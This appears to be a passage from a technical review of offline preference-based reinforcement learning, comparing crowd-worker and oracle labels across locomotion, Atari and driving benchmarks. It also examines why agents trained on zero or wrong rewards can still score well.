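Yuan and colleagues trained agents with three offline algorithms and two kinds of reward model, with three runs per score. (In their tables, "Oracle" means an agent trained on the true reward, and "ST" marks agents trained on oracle labels.)

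| Algorithm and tasks | True reward | Ordinary network, oracle → crowd | Transformer, oracle → crowd |
|---|---|---|---|
| IQL, locomotion | 82 | 74 → 73 | 70 → 69 |
| IQL, AntMaze | 57 | 59 → 56 | 58 → 56 |
| IQL, robot hand | 59 | 53 → 49 | 55 → 54 |
| CQL, locomotion | 78 | 51 → 50 | 52 → 56 |
| CQL, AntMaze | 51 | 29 → 37 | 46 → 50 |
| CQL, robot hand | 2 | 42 → 40 | 42 → 42 |
| TD3BC, locomotion | 76 | 75 → 52 | 63 → 72 |
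| TD3BC, AntMaze | 19 | 28 → 24 | 22 → 25 |
| TD3BC, robot hand | 14 | 3 → 2 | 5 → 6 |

The true-reward score for TD3BC on locomotion is unreliable, because its three Walker results repeat IQL's down to the standard deviations.

With IQL, crowd labels worked about as well as oracle labels. The largest gap, four points on the robot hand, comes almost entirely from one dataset, where agents trained on crowd labels averaged 91 with a standard deviation of 62, while those trained on oracle labels scored 127. A single failed run probably explains the gap, since two runs at 127 and one at 19 would produce that average and standard deviation.

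Agents trained on crowd labels with TD3BC and the ordinary network did clearly worse than those trained on oracle labels on all nine locomotion datasets. But crowd labels gave better results on average than oracle labels when a transformer learned from them on the same datasets. The crowd labels must therefore have contained useful information that TD3BC and the ordinary network together did not use.

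The two studies contradict each other on which reward model suits human labels. Both trained IQL agents on Hopper's medium-replay dataset:

| Labels | Ordinary network | Transformer |
|---|---|---|
| 500 from the researchers (Kim and colleagues) | 12 | 85 |
| 2,000 from the crowd (Yuan and colleagues) | 87 | 23 |

Kim and colleagues argue that people's judgments call for a transformer, which fits the first row but not the second. The studies also differ in segment length, and Yuan and colleagues averaged three ordinary networks, which may have made that model more reliable. In both studies, the choice of reward model changed the score by more than 60 points, far more than the choice between human and oracle labels typically does.

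### Where crowd labels did better

Yuan and colleagues also tested five Atari games and three driving tasks:

| Task | True reward | Oracle labels | Crowd labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boxing | 78 | 62 | 65 |
| Breakout | 80 | 3 | 34 |
| Enduro | 197 | 190 | 192 |
| Pong | 14.5 | 18.5 | 18.6 |
| Qbert | 11,013 | 8,171 | 11,302 |
| Driving: cruising (success rate) | 71% | 55% | 62% |
| Driving: left turn | 53% | 52% | 70% |
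| Driving: avoiding cars that cut in | 85% | 81% | 80% |

Agents trained on crowd labels scored higher than those trained on oracle labels on seven of the eight tasks, although the differences on Boxing, Enduro and Pong were smaller than the spread between runs. The advantage was clearest on Breakout and the left turn.

Yuan and colleagues suggest that people notice details of a game that its points don't capture. On Breakout, they might see that the paddle missed the ball. The clips last only two seconds, so two clips will often have the same score or differ by a single brick, which leaves an oracle little basis for choosing between them. In 2018, an agent trained on contractors' labels had done worse on Breakout than one trained on the oracle's because it learned to value hitting the ball over scoring. An offline agent has less opportunity to develop a strange strategy from such a preference,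 since it can't try out new behavior.

The advantage of human labels on the left turn has a simpler explanation. The programmed reward adds up eight terms, including progress, lane changes and time, while the score counts only successful drives. The workers' rules prioritized reaching the goal and avoiding collisions, which matched the score more closely than the reward did. An oracle that applied the same rules might have done just as well, so the advantage may come from the written rules rather than from human perception.

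In a smaller experiment, Yuan and colleagues collected 100 new crowd labels for each of several ways of choosing queries. On Hopper's medium-replay dataset, agents scored 63 when queries were chosen by ensemble disagreement, 45 with PEBBLE's entropy rule and 43 with random queries. These results fit the concern that the entropy rule selects too many pairs people can't tell apart, though each score is an average of only three runs.

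On a medium-sized maze, the scores were 64, 63 and 47. The entropy result is identical, including its standard deviation, to the one Yuan and colleagues report elsewhere for 2,000 labels, so one of the two may be a copying error. If both are right, increasing the number of labels from 100 to 2,000 made no difference on this dataset. The 100 labels may have been unusually well chosen, or the quality of the reward may hardly matter on this dataset.

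### Recordings that need no reward

Shin, Dragan and Brown (2023), in *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning*, tested many D4RL datasets for this problem. They erased the rewards, replaced them all with zero or with one constant, and trained agents as usual. If an agent still does well, a high score on that dataset can't show that a learned reward is good. These are some of the returns they got with an algorithm called AWR, averaged over three runs:

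| Dataset | True reward | Constant reward | Zero reward | Random policy | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, medium-replay | 1,046 | 1,127 | 955 | 18 | 0% |
| Hopper, medium-expert | 623 | 616 | 587 | 18 | 1% |
| Half-cheetah, medium | 4,096 | 3,984 | 3,898 | −286 | 3% |
| Half-cheetah, random | 11 | −49 | −48 | −286 | 20% |
| Merging traffic, random | 160 | 85 | 86 | 117 | 58% |
| Medium maze, steering a ball | 135 | 31 | 35 | 45 | 86% |

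The loss is the gap between the true-reward score and the best of the three alternative scores, divided by the gap between the true-reward score and the worst. Shin and colleagues kept the datasets with a loss of about 20% or more. One of these, a kitchen task, is a doubtful choice, because its scores with the true reward and with zero reward both round to 0.3, and another algorithm showed no loss on it.

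The list includes six of the nine locomotion datasets in Uni-RLHF, possibly in earlier versions, and the loss was at most 11% on each of the six. The result depends somewhat on the algorithm, since BCQ lost 34% on Hopper's medium-expert dataset, calculated with a slightly different formula. *Offline Preference-Based Apprenticeship Learning* (2021), an earlier version of the paper, warned that many of these benchmarks don't suit reward learning, well before either human-label study.

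### Why a wrong reward can work

For AWR, the algebra shows what happens. The algorithm imitates the recorded actions but gives more weight to those that turned out well:

$$\max_\pi \sum \log \pi(a \mid s)\, \exp\left(\frac{R - V(s)}{\beta}\right)$$

Here $R$ is the return that followed action $a$ in the recording, $V(s)$ is the average return from that state, and $\beta$ controls how much the difference between them affects the action's weight. If every reward is zero, then $R$ and $V(s)$ are zero, every action has a weight of 1, and the agent copies the recordings, which is enough to perform well when they come from an expert.

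Some agents outperform the recordings they were trained on, which copying doesn't explain. In *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Li, Misra and colleagues trained Hopper agents on zero rewards, random rewards and the true reward with its sign reversed. Many of these agents performed much better than the policies that produced the data, and a few beat agents trained on the true reward. The researchers found similar effects with several algorithms, including IQL and CQL, on dozens of datasets.

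They attribute this to offline algorithms treating anything outside the recorded data as bad, because the agent can't try an action to check an optimistic guess about it. The agent therefore learns behavior that keeps it within the data for a long time. If the recordings stop whenever something goes wrong, this is nearly the same as doing the task.

One of their examples is a grid with a key to reach and lava to avoid. The recordings stop when the agent touches lava, while an agent that reaches the key can stay there indefinitely. Suppose an episode lasts 100 steps and the algorithm assumes a reward of −1 for every step beyond the end of a recording. With all recorded rewards set to zero, a path that hits lava after 20 steps totals −80, and a path that reaches the key and stays there totals 0. If touching lava earns 1 point and reaching the key loses 1, the totals become −79 and −1, and the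 agent still heads for the key.

Li and colleagues prove that a sufficiently cautious algorithm does well if either the reward is correct or the recordings favor good behavior. Random and multi-task recordings are therefore the most informative for testing a reward. In Shin and colleagues' maze data, for example, a ball travels between random locations, so an agent can stay within the recordings while heading anywhere, and only the reward determines where it goes. Broader recordings also make an agent more sensitive to mistakes in its reward.

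### What the human-label scores can show

Neither human-label study reports agents trained on zero or random rewards, so the scores alone don't show how much the labels contributed. When crowd and oracle labels give the same result on Half-cheetah, the labels may be equally good, or the agent may do nearly as well without them.

With CQL on three robot-hand datasets of expert behavior, agents trained on the true reward scored about zero, while those trained on crowd labels with the ordinary network scored between 103 and 121. This gap is more likely to come from a technical failure in CQL, perhaps caused by the scale of the true reward, than from human labels capturing the tasks better than the programmed reward. Agents that avoided the failure could probably score well just by copying the expert. Yuan and colleagues left out expert recordings for Atari because imitation is enough there,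 but they kept them for the robot hand.

On Hopper's medium-replay dataset, some agents trained on human labels scored only 12 or 23, although Shin and colleagues' agents did well there with a constant reward. A bad learned reward can thus be worse than an uninformative one. Low scores on these benchmarks can reveal some bad rewards, but a high score doesn't show that the reward model learned what people wanted.

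Breakout and the left turn provide better evidence, since scores on both varied widely with the source of the reward. Shin and colleagues' own pilot study is also informative, despite being tiny. They recruited six people, who each labeled 100 random pairs from the medium maze, and trained agents on 15 labels at a time. On a scale from 0 for a random policy to 100 for the true reward, the scores were approximately:

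| Labels | Random queries | Ensemble disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle | 72 | 86 |
| One participant at a time, average | 83 | 81 |
| All six participants' labels pooled | 87 | 87 |

On the same scale, an agent with zero reward scores −11, so the labels clearly mattered. With random queries, the participants' individual scores ranged only from 80 to 87. All six participants also taught an agent to circle an open arena counterclockwise. The advantage over the oracle may be due to chance or to small differences between the experiments. A path through a maze is much easier to judge than a robot's gait, so the finding may not apply to harder tasks.

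*Listwise Reward Estimation for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) addresses this problem with a collection of datasets designed to show the effect of the learned reward. It also introduces LiRE, a method that arranges segments in a ranked list. If A ranks above B and B above C, the gap between A and C must be larger than the gap between A and B. A single comparison doesn't provide this information. LiRE outperformed ordinary pairwise learning on these data even with fewer labels. Crowd labels for datasets like these would make a much better test than more labels for Half-cheetah.

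### Labels given during training

Even a perfect offline comparison would leave out the feedback between labels and behavior in the 2017 method and PEBBLE. In these methods, one worker's mistake can lead the agent toward unhelpful behavior, although later labels can correct it. An offline agent gets no such correction, but its cautious training limits how far it can stray.

The same two groups also trained agents online with human labels, but they offered videos as evidence and did not compare human and oracle labels. Kim and colleagues used PEBBLE's procedure and 300 human queries to teach Hopper to flip twice in one jump. An agent with an ordinary reward model failed, probably because a single step doesn't show how many flips the robot has completed. Yuan and colleagues used 200 queries to teach a walker to do repeated front flips. People labeled behavior while the agent trained, and the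 reward model was updated after every 50 new labels.

*Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering*, by the crowd-labeling company Toloka, describes training Hopper to do a backflip with the *imitation* library and an added interface for crowd workers. The code requests 9,000 comparisons, ten times as many as the 2017 backflip used. At the suggested prices, with three to five workers per pair, the labels would cost about $54 to $180 before fees.

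The code also records a win for the second clip if most workers report that a video failed to load. An oracle experiment would never reveal this mistake. Toloka shows a video of the trained agent but reports no score.
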